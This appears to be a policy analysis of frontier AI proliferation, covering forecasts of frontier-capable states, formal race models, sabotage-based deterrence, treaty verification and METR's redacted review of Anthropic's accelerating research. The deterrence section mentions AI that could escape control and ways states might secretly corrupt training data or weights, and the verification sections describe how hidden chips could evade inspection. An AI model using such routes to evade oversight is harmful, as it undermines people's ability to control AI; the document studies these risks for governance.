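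Europe 2031 expects the United States to have a little under 70% of the world's AI compute in 2031, China around 15%, Europe about 5%, and all other countries 11%. A much more ambitious European policy might raise Europe's share to 15%, mostly by reducing America's. The default forecast does not rule out newcomers, though it looks discouraging for them. France would have 37% of Europe's 21 gigawatts, or nearly 8 gigawatts, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI used at the end of 2025. However, the forecast counts data centres by location, and foreign companies would own or rent many of those in France. French developers would need a large part of that capacity for themselves.

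China's developers share only about a tenth of the world's compute and have stayed within months of the frontier. A country with 2% might therefore support one frontier developer if it concentrated its chips in a single company, but it would then lose the competition that helped Japan and China.

### The forecast for 2030

The moving-frontier forecast uses the last row of the probability table to predict how many states will be frontier-capable at the end of 2030. The strongest reason to expect easy conditions is that algorithms are becoming more efficient, and the strongest reason to expect hard ones is that AI is speeding up the leaders' research. The forecast gives hard conditions an 80% probability because followers already depend on American chips, and faster research by the leaders would worsen the followers' position.

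The calculation treats the United States as certain to remain and gives China an 85% chance, because it has lagged by as much as 14 months.

| Frontier-capable states at the end of 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| One | 7% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 25% |
| Four | 10% |
| Five or more | 12% |

The central estimate is two states, with an 80% range of two to four. The average is nearly three because a few outcomes with many new states raise it. France and South Korea account for much of the chance of a third state. A reasonable split would give France 30%, South Korea 20% and the other eight programmes about 6% each, which keeps the average across the ten programmes at 10%. The probability of five or more states is perhaps a little too high, because a pooled developer would absorb some of the national efforts.

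The forecast for a fixed goal is the number of states that could, by the end of 2030, train a model from scratch that is as good as the best public model of December 2026. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance continues to halve every eight months, it will fall by a factor of 64 in four years. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would then take about 1.6 × 10²⁴, and the final run would cost roughly $2 million.

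Skill will then matter more than money. 机器之心 reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models from 2024 and 2025 did equally well on Anthropic's measure of initial training, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Anthropic now uses thousands of practice environments, and a newcomer would have to build or obtain its own.

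Earlier programmes with fixed goals succeeded 56% to 71% of the time. At those rates, six or seven of the ten candidates would succeed. Perhaps 15 other countries will try less seriously, and if a quarter of them succeed, that adds about four. Including the United States and China, the central estimate is 12 states, with a range of six to 20. Many of these states may never train such a model, because they will be able to download a better one.

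Several developments would change these forecasts:

- If Mistral or a South Korean group released a model less than nine months behind the leader in 2027 and stayed that close with its next one, three would become the central estimate for the frontier.
- If governments signed contracts by the end of 2027 for the roughly three million chips that Leicht's pooled project would need, its chance would rise well above 6%. A declaration of intent should hardly change it.
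- If China's lag stayed above twelve months for a year, or METR found the same acceleration at other American companies and it was still increasing, the probability of only one frontier-capable state would rise well above 7%.
- If the United States began to refuse chips to allies, most of the ten programmes would fall to 5% or below. A binding promise to supply them would have the opposite effect.
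- If Chinese developers stopped releasing their weights, both forecasts should fall, but the estimate of 12 would fall further because the less experienced states rely on open models most.

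## How more developers would change the race

A third or fourth frontier-capable state would join a race that already has about a dozen developers. Racing means cutting safety work because a rival might finish first. A developer that would like three more months to test a model may release it after one month, and its rivals hurry too because they also fear being beaten. All of them then take risks that none would take without competition. Most formal models of such races find that extra competitors increase the danger, but a newcomer's distance from the leader often matters more than the number of competitors.

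### Two teams and five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is given a random capability between zero and a maximum called µ, then chooses a safety level between zero (no precautions) and one (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins the race.

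Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, while another has a capability of 0.6 and chooses 0.4. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so the weaker but less careful team wins by 0.2 to 0.1. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, here 40%, and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the loser's precautions.

The model also includes a measure of how much a team minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the enmity if a rival's AI works. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

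In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has an equal chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety slightly, it gains a better chance of winning, but if it wins it is also more likely to cause a disaster. For each unit of safety it gives up, the two effects are:

gain = safety × enmity ÷ µ

loss = 1 ÷ number of teams

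The team stops cutting safety when these are equal, which gives:

safety = µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

With µ and enmity both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Enmity matters just as much as the number of teams. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are no more dangerous than two with an enmity of 1.

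The results change when teams know more, or when skill matters more than cutting corners (a high µ). The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, enmity 1: two teams | µ = 1, enmity 1: five teams | µ = 4, enmity 0.5: two teams | µ = 4, enmity 0.5: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
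| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

Extra teams reduce the risk only when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The risk falls by less than one percentage point in this example, so this is a poor argument for encouraging more developers.

### Later models with many competitors

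*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share of them on speed. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects reaching the goal to do more harm than good, because dropping out would not protect a company from a catastrophe caused by a rival.

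*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each laboratory gets the full commercial benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the added danger.

| Laboratories | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
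| Two | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule on speed | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% input from a scenario, so the levels are not forecasts. The comparison is more informative because Gan assumes that extra laboratories add no danger if everyone's pace stays the same. The whole increase therefore comes from the laboratories' incentive to go faster. The increase stops at four laboratories because they are then already putting as much computing power into research as the model allows.

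Given these results, it matters whether we count governments or companies as the teams. In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case, with µ and enmity at 1, going from two teams to three raises the risk from 50% to 67%, while going from 12 to 13 raises it only from 91.7% to 92.3%. A third state could therefore make a large difference if governments control the race, but a thirteenth developer would hardly change anything if companies decide how fast to go. At present, the company-led description fits the United States better, since its five developers compete with each other as well as with China.

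### What information does

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. Teams that learn they are just behind or just ahead of a rival have a reason to cut corners. But each team chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot respond to what a rival does later.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. In their model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that public information is usually safer than private information, except when a small lead is enough to decide the race.

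States can also race against a rival that isn't racing. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on two American crash programmes, points out that Nazi Germany decided against its own Manhattan Project in 1942, and that the Soviet Union decided against a build-up of long-range missiles in 1958. The United States raced both times. Each new AI programme could lead other governments to make the same mistake, especially if its announcements are more ambitious than its budget.

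AI developers release new systems every few months and can adjust their plans each time, so the race models with repeated choices probably describe them better. This favours openness, but public test scores would not provide enough of it, because the leading developers' internal systems are ahead of the ones they release.

### Why distance from the leader matters

When every team knows everyone's capability, Armstrong and colleagues find a simple rule for the leader:

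leader's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. If it took more precautions, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own and overtake. Adding a third team further behind does not change this limit, because the leader is still only 0.3 ahead of its nearest rival.

The model assumes that every team minds losing equally. If enmity varies, the rival that most limits the leading team's safety level is the one for which the team's lead divided by enmity is smallest. A friendly competitor 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.5, while a hostile one 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1 allows only 0.3. An American developer may therefore worry more about a Chinese rival three months behind than about a domestic one that is almost level.

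A closer race is not always more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A follower waits if it has little chance of winning or does not greatly mind losing. The dangerous follower is hostile and too far behind to win safely, but just capable enough to win by gambling on technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could compete with safer technology, and the risk would fall.

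An experiment gives this idea some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but put their winnings at risk. Players who had fallen behind, or whose opponent had just chosen the unsafe option, chose it more often. The researchers found this only after their planned hypotheses had failed, so it needs to be replicated. The players also risked only their own payoffs, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

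A large lead can let the leader slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster depends on how far the most advanced company has gone beyond what safety research can handle. In their "pacing" strategy, the follower races to catch up, while the leader can stop and wait for safety research or the follower. The follower adds no danger while it is behind, because the leader has already reached the same capabilities. This arrangement is stable only if the companies think the danger is high enough, and both race if they think it is low.

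*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two states choosing whether to race towards superintelligence. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they think losing control would be extremely harmful. When the gap is wider, the leader may pause while the other continues.

Nearly all these models of leaders and followers have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also models two players, acknowledges that the real race may include companies and smaller states. Stafford and colleagues extend their model to three players. In that version, the safest arrangement is one leader and two followers when hostility is low or the followers' technology is weak, and a three-way tie when hostility is high and even the less advanced technology could win.

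### Three possible entrants

A newcomer two years behind would fail the twelve-month test for frontier capability and would have little effect on the leaders' daily decisions. Under Gan's formula for the commercial contest, it would have about an 8% chance of winning against two tied leaders. In a race where the first to arrive takes everything, its chance would be close to zero.

This state would matter more if the leaders wanted to pause. If they stopped completely and it kept its pace, it would catch up in two years. For now, Chinese developers limit how long the United States could pause much more than this state does, because they are only months behind. The newcomer would become important only if the United States and China paused together.

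A state three months behind would have about a 29% chance in the same contest, close to the 33% for a third competitor level with the leaders, so the leaders would have to take it seriously. But France and South Korea are the most likely newcomers, and both are American allies. American developers already have closer rivals at home, so a friendly newcomer would probably add little pressure on them. It might add more pressure on China, which could see it as another competitor on the American side. A hostile state at the same distance would be much worse, because it would resemble the follower that Stafford and colleagues worry about most.

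The effect of a pooled project depends on what its members would otherwise have done. Suppose four national programmes merge, and count the United States and China as one team each. If all four would have been serious competitors, the merger reduces the number of teams from six to three, which lowers the risk from 83% to 67% in Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case. If all four would have stayed far behind, the merger creates a third serious competitor and raises the risk from 50% to 67%.

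Past programmes make the second case more likely, since most national efforts never catch up with the leader. A pooled project could then make the race more dangerous even though it reduced the number of programmes. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers as the most helpful way to change the number of teams, but their model does not allow for a merger turning several weak teams into a strong one.

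### The case for several centres of development

The main argument for more developers is that a single leader might dominate everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" among people who expect AI to take over AI research. They think progress would then speed up so much that even a small lead could become impossible to close, and the leader could use it to gain military superiority. Governments that believe this have a strong reason to want a developer of their own, or at least one in a country they trust.

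Several centres would reduce this fear only if they had similar capabilities. If a small lead can become permanent, a developer two years behind offers no protection. A close competitor would therefore reassure others most, but it would also be the most likely to intensify the race. It might still be worth having, because a world with one dominant power could be worse than a somewhat faster race.

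A state that enters the race out of fear can also make that fear more justified. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race. Other states may see a new developer as an attempt to race even if its government announced it purely as insurance.

A newcomer might help by being more careful than the leaders. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project designed to put safety before speed could encourage private developers to be more cautious. In their model, one company's credible promise to slow down makes its rivals slow down too. A pooled project owned by governments might make such a promise more easily than a company with impatient investors.

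Gan is less optimistic about setting an example. When one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals follow only if the prize for winning is large compared with what each laboratory would have anyway. The prize must be more than three times that amount with three laboratories, eight times with four and 15 times with five. Rivals are therefore less likely to imitate a careful newcomer when there are more laboratories. The newcomer would also have to be good enough for customers to choose it, and its members would have to resist speeding up when it fell behind.

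Different developers might at least make different mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are similar, and that companies sometimes wait to learn from a rival's experience. A newcomer with its own methods could therefore teach the others something about safety, but one that distilled the leaders' models or copied their published techniques would probably repeat many of their errors.

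### More chances of accident, theft and misuse

The reply to all these arguments is that every developer is another place where something can go wrong. Suppose each of 12 developers has an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is:

1 − 0.98¹² = 22%

A thirteenth developer as careful as the others would raise this to 23%. One with a 10% chance of an accident would raise it to 29%. These rates are invented, but they show why the newcomer's standards matter more than the increase in the number of developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those willing to abandon safety may be the first to reach superintelligence, so the industry's average level of care would offer little reassurance.

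Thieves will also look for the developer with the weakest security. A new developer might be an easy target, because it would have less experience protecting its models and might be in a hurry. But thieves have little reason to steal a model two years behind the frontier while they can download a better one from China. The risk of theft is greater for a state three months behind, especially if its model can do something useful to an attacker that no open-weight model can.

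The risk of misuse also depends on how a new developer's safeguards compare with those of existing developers. Terrorists gain little from another model that refuses the same requests as current models, but a single capable developer with poor safeguards could undo the precautions of all the others. One careful project shared by several countries would add less to this risk than several rushed but equally capable national projects.

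### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can restrain each other without trusting each other. If one state seemed about to build an AI that could escape control or let that state dominate its rivals, the rivals would sabotage the project. Knowing this, no state would try to build one. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading powers.

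A rival would begin with spying. It could then secretly corrupt training data or a model's weights, openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and in an extreme case bomb the building. Putting a data centre underground would offer limited protection, because hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it, and it could take three to five times as long to build.

The proposal has the advantage of needing no treaty. It also gives a state that is behind a way to stop the leader without racing, which might make the capable but frustrated follower less likely to gamble. But the follower has to recognise the dangerous moment early enough to act. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know much less, so its government could easily attack too early or too late.

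More parties would make this judgement harder. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a project to be disabled if any rival considers its risk unacceptable, so the state least willing to accept risk would set the limit. If each rival had an independent 10% chance of attacking a particular project, four rivals would make the chance of at least one attack 34%. The true increase might be smaller, because each state could wait for another to take the risk. Four states also have 12 relationships in which one threatens another, compared with two for a pair of states. The victim of a secret attack might not know whom to blame and could retaliate against the wrong country.

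Sabotage would also achieve less in a crowded race. Disabling a single leading project could stop progress at the frontier for months, but when several developers are close together, disabling one mostly passes the lead to the next. An attacker trying to stop US progress would have to disable several companies' data centres at once, which would look much more like the start of a war.

Some states can sabotage a frontier AI project without being able to build one. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites Iran's use of drones against data centres, and Iran has no frontier developer. A third frontier-capable state would therefore add a target, but not necessarily an attacker. If several governments pooled resources to build the new project, an attack on it would damage property belonging to all of them, which might deter attackers more than any one member could alone.

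Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge their scheme works only if the parties act rationally and understand one another's limits. They want governments to say in advance what would provoke an attack, build large data centres away from cities, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Two governments could perhaps settle these rules in private. With four or more, a rule that most accepted would still fail if one government able to attack rejected it.

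## Agreements and verification with more developers

An AI agreement between the United States and China involves one pair of governments. Each extra party adds a pair with everyone already at the table, so pairs multiply much faster than parties:

number of pairs = parties × (parties − 1) ÷ 2

Two states form one pair, five form 10 pairs, and ten form 45 pairs. Unanimity also becomes less likely as the number of states grows. If each government had an independent 90% chance of accepting a draft, two would both accept it 81% of the time, but ten would all accept it only 35% of the time.

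Governments usually negotiate over one shared text instead of striking 45 separate bargains, so counting pairs overstates the difficulty of large negotiations. Some governments also matter much more than others. The United States and China have about 82% of the world's AI compute between them, so a limit on training that applied only to those two would cover most of the capacity to break it. Blocs reduce the number of negotiating parties too. The EU's 27 members already negotiate trade agreements as one party, and a pooled AI developer would give its members a reason to do the same for AI. Suppliers can also penalise a government that stays out. If Nvidia could sell only to states that had signed, most of the ten candidate programmes would have to stop unless their governments signed.

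An agreement needs the consent of the states that could undermine it, a much smaller group than the states with an interest in it. The two to four frontier-capable states forecast for 2030 would form between one and six pairs. Even so, a third or fourth state could undermine a pause agreed by the leaders. A follower such as France would have a good reason to refuse to sign, because signing would keep it behind them, while staying out would let it catch up.

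### What the nuclear powers offered everyone else

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons by agreement failed when only one state had them. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear materials and plants. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. In this case a second strong party made agreement easier.

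The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and presented identical drafts in 1967. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that had exploded a device before that year. Two of them, France and China, did not join until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty has therefore never covered every state with nuclear weapons, though about 190 states have joined it.

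The states that promised not to build a bomb kept their right to civil nuclear technology and received a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. They also gained some assurance about their neighbours, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil material to weapons. This assurance has probably been worth more than the promise of disarmament, since all five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. It also helped that many of these states already had little wish for a bomb.

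Countries that exported nuclear technology reinforced the treaty by restricting sales to countries outside it. After India's 1974 test, seven of these exporters began meeting to agree on common rules, and their Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members. Since 1992, members have generally required customers other than the five recognised nuclear powers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a change, but powerful members get their way more often. In 2008 the United States persuaded the others to exempt India from this requirement, although India had never signed the treaty.

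Belfield (2024) proposes similar arrangements for AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would certify how each state regulates its frontier developers, and only certified states could import advanced chips. AI suppliers would be easier to organise than nuclear suppliers because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the nuclear group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz also reviews, adds a promise to share the benefits of AI widely.

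States that gave up frontier AI would probably ask for more than the NPT's members did. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses no export industry, but one that stops training frontier models might. In return, it would want chips for other uses and guaranteed access to the leaders' models, though the American licence order of June 2026 has made such a guarantee harder to believe. The NPT also defines nuclear powers as states that tested a bomb before a cutoff date, which is a permanent fact about them. A similar rule would work poorly for AI because a developer can fall behind the frontier within a year, so a fixed list of AI powers would soon be wrong.

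Hatz also notes the criticism that supplier clubs divide the world into states with the technology and states without it. A practical objection is that if a club mainly threatens to cut outsiders off, they have a reason to make their own chips, and each one that succeeds weakens the threat.

### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by late November 2026

The American and Chinese governments have mostly agreed to talk and to warn each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week both governments had announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two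 statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans write "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), another ChinaTechNews.com report. Two days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

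In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They still agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). As an example, Bessent said after returning home that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the trip's main achievements.

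An agreement to require human approval for attacks would be very hard to check. An inspector could perhaps confirm that a person has to approve an attack, but not that the person has time to think about it, and either government could change the software after the inspector left. Nothing announced so far limits which AI systems either country may train or lets one country inspect the other.

Chips remain in dispute. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, this time to cover chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Leaving chips out of the September talks probably made a quick result possible. But chips are what the United States could most easily offer China in return for inspections, so a more serious agreement would have to include them. The leaders planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit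 in Miami.

### What states without a frontier developer can influence

Most governments are not in these talks, and their laws place few duties on model developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 jurisdictions that it classifies as having no frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost every public body that evaluates models lacked the power to act on its findings.

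The EU has more influence because developers want to sell there, but how far that influence extends beyond Europe depends on the rule. If a rule requires only extra documents, a developer can write them for European customers and sell the same model elsewhere without them. A rule that requires changes to the model itself has a wider effect, because maintaining a separate model for each market would be expensive.

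States that supply the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, could also undermine a chip-based agreement by refusing to enforce it. Any one of them could do this alone, so the leaders would need to include them all in negotiations even if none of them ever trained a frontier model.

Other countries can contribute inspectors, testers and a neutral place to work. Schwab and colleagues think middle powers could build the systems needed to make binding treaties for frontier developers work, though they do not expect middle powers acting individually to write those treaties. The nuclear precedent supports this view, since the IAEA has its headquarters in Austria, which has no nuclear weapons or nuclear power stations.

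### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement on frontier AI could include limits on training, safety tests before release, and measures to protect model weights from theft. Inspectors would need different evidence to verify each.

| Evidence | What it helps to check | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Training limits | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Available now, but a registry that follows each chip is a proposal |
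| Data-centre inspection | Training limits, security | Whether the declared chips are there and who can reach the weights | Technically possible now, but international inspection is a proposal |
| Power use | Training limits | The rough size of a site | Works now for large sites |
| Checks on computing workloads | Training limits | Whether chips are doing undeclared work | Mostly proposals |
| Staff interviews | All three | Plans, hidden projects and ignored rules | Work now if the developer consents |
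| Outside evaluators | Safety tests, security | What a model can do and whether its safeguards hold | Work now, mostly by voluntary arrangement |

Regulators usually define a large training run by the number of operations it uses, and Belfield describes 10²⁶ as the emerging standard in 2024. Schwab and colleagues use the same figure, taken from a Californian law, to classify France and Canada as having no frontier developer. But an agreement that counted only runs above that size would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier. Belfield had warned that chip-based proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly.

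The limit will also get harder to enforce. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a developer needs about 29,000 chips to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a developer could train an equally good model four years later with about 450 chips. An inspector can hardly overlook a building with 29,000 AI chips, but 450 would fit in an ordinary server room. Counting chips therefore works better for stopping a developer from training models far beyond the frontier than for stopping others from reproducing today's models.

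Monitoring power use has a similar weakness. OpenAI's computers drew about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, so 29,000 chips would need about 32 megawatts. A grid operator would notice a new site of that size. But OpenAI was already using 1,900 megawatts, and the same run in its existing data centres would account for less than 2% of that. Meter readings also don't show whether chips are training a model or serving customers.

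Workload checks would try to fill this gap. In one proposal that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about what it is computing, which should make the method easier for companies to accept. Random checks can be very effective. If 1% of a developer's chips were doing forbidden work and each check were reliable, an auditor who tested 300 would find at least one of them 95% of the time:

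1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

However, the auditor can only test chips on the list. A hidden data centre would escape however many checks the auditor made.

Safety testing is the most developed part of verification. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, but all five are American. Evaluators also need to know that the model a company releases is the one they tested. The company could give them a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which would change if anyone altered even one parameter. Inspectors could later compare it with the model in use. The fingerprint is easy to compute, but the comparison requires access to the company's computers. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without permission, as British and American testers did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. But by then anyone could download it, so the tests came too late to prevent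 its release.

Security is harder to check. In 2024, Belfield judged that no company had reached the third of five levels on a RAND security scale. Reaching that level means being able to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Outside experts can measure a company's security by trying to break in, but a list of the weaknesses they found would also help a thief, so a government would be reluctant to let a rival's experts compile one.

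### Shared suppliers and home-made chips

If five new developers all trained on Nvidia's chips, counting their hardware would take little extra work, because Nvidia already knows how many chips it has made and who bought them. TSMC manufactures most of Nvidia's chips and also makes the ones Google and Amazon design for themselves, so its records provide a check on all three companies. An inspection agency with access to these records could estimate the world's supply of AI compute about as well with 20 developers as with ten.

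The suppliers' records become less useful after the first sale. Nvidia's accounts, for example, include the chips smuggled into China but do not show where they went. Belfield proposes a registry with a unique number for every advanced chip, and random audits to confirm that the registered owner still has it. Later chips could report their own location. Registering new chips would be much easier than registering the millions already in use.

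A state that makes its own chips removes even the first record, because it controls the factory, the accounts and often the buyers. Suppose foreign analysts estimate that such a state has made one million chips, each as fast as an H100, and that their estimate could be wrong by 10% in either direction. The state might then have 100,000 chips that nobody else knows about. At the same assumed speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in:

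10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

The state could complete 12 such runs in a year without using a single declared chip.

An error of 10% is easy to make. If the analysts knew exactly how many silicon wafers entered the factory and assumed that 35% of the dies worked, a true yield of 38.5% would give the state 10% more chips than they thought. Real estimates have differed by much more than that. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's output in 2025 was twice McGuire's. The same percentage error also hides more chips as production grows. If the state made ten million chips, a 10% error could hide a million chips, with nearly as much computing power as Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

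Counting chips is still possible when a country makes its own, because advanced chips come from a small number of factories, and Huawei's depend on memory from very few suppliers. Inspectors based at those factories could count every chip as it left, and might learn more about Huawei's chips than anyone knows about smuggled Nvidia ones. But the Chinese government would have to let the inspectors in, whereas Nvidia keeps its records for business reasons, regardless of what Beijing agrees to.

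The number of separate chip industries matters more for verification than the number of developers. If France or South Korea reached the frontier with Nvidia chips, outsiders could still count the new developer's hardware. If China replaced its Nvidia chips with Huawei's, an existing developer would become much harder to check.

American export controls may be encouraging this change. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own. The change has done little harm so far, since Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's. The controls also give the United States something to bargain with. But if they slow China for several years and then stop working, an agreement between the two countries could be harder to verify in the 2030s than it would be today.

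### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's recent assessment of Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn when a developer cooperates, though even a developer that invites inspectors in may not let them publish what they find. METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the time of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic's employees about fifteen times and examined internal figures on training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI in research. METR described its access as "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The access included test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let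 it use its models for free.

In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it did so for most of the key evidence. METR could still disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

These terms were much better than silent censorship, but nobody outside the two organisations can check METR's reading of the redacted evidence. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

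Access clearly helped in one case, when Anthropic published a risk report in August and gave METR a fuller private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it put the central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public could not have learned this from the public version alone.

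Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy, because information that helped its rivals go faster would give everyone more reason to cut safety work. Publishing the evidence that would let the public judge the danger could therefore increase that danger.

A British parliamentary committee has tested the limits of this argument. In September, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed mandatory testing among the subjects it might raise with four AI companies (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). In November its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. In a letter, the company's head of UK and Ireland accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at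 Anthropic*, 2026).

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, arguing that a company can keep information from the public and still show it to a committee in confidence. He asks for a copy by 11 December. The distinction is sound, though every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would be harder for an American company to refuse.

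The dispute will matter more if governments try to regulate how fast AI improves itself. According to White's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on this. Inspectors could not tell from chip records whether a company was complying. They would need internal data on its research progress, similar to the data that METR saw but could not publish.

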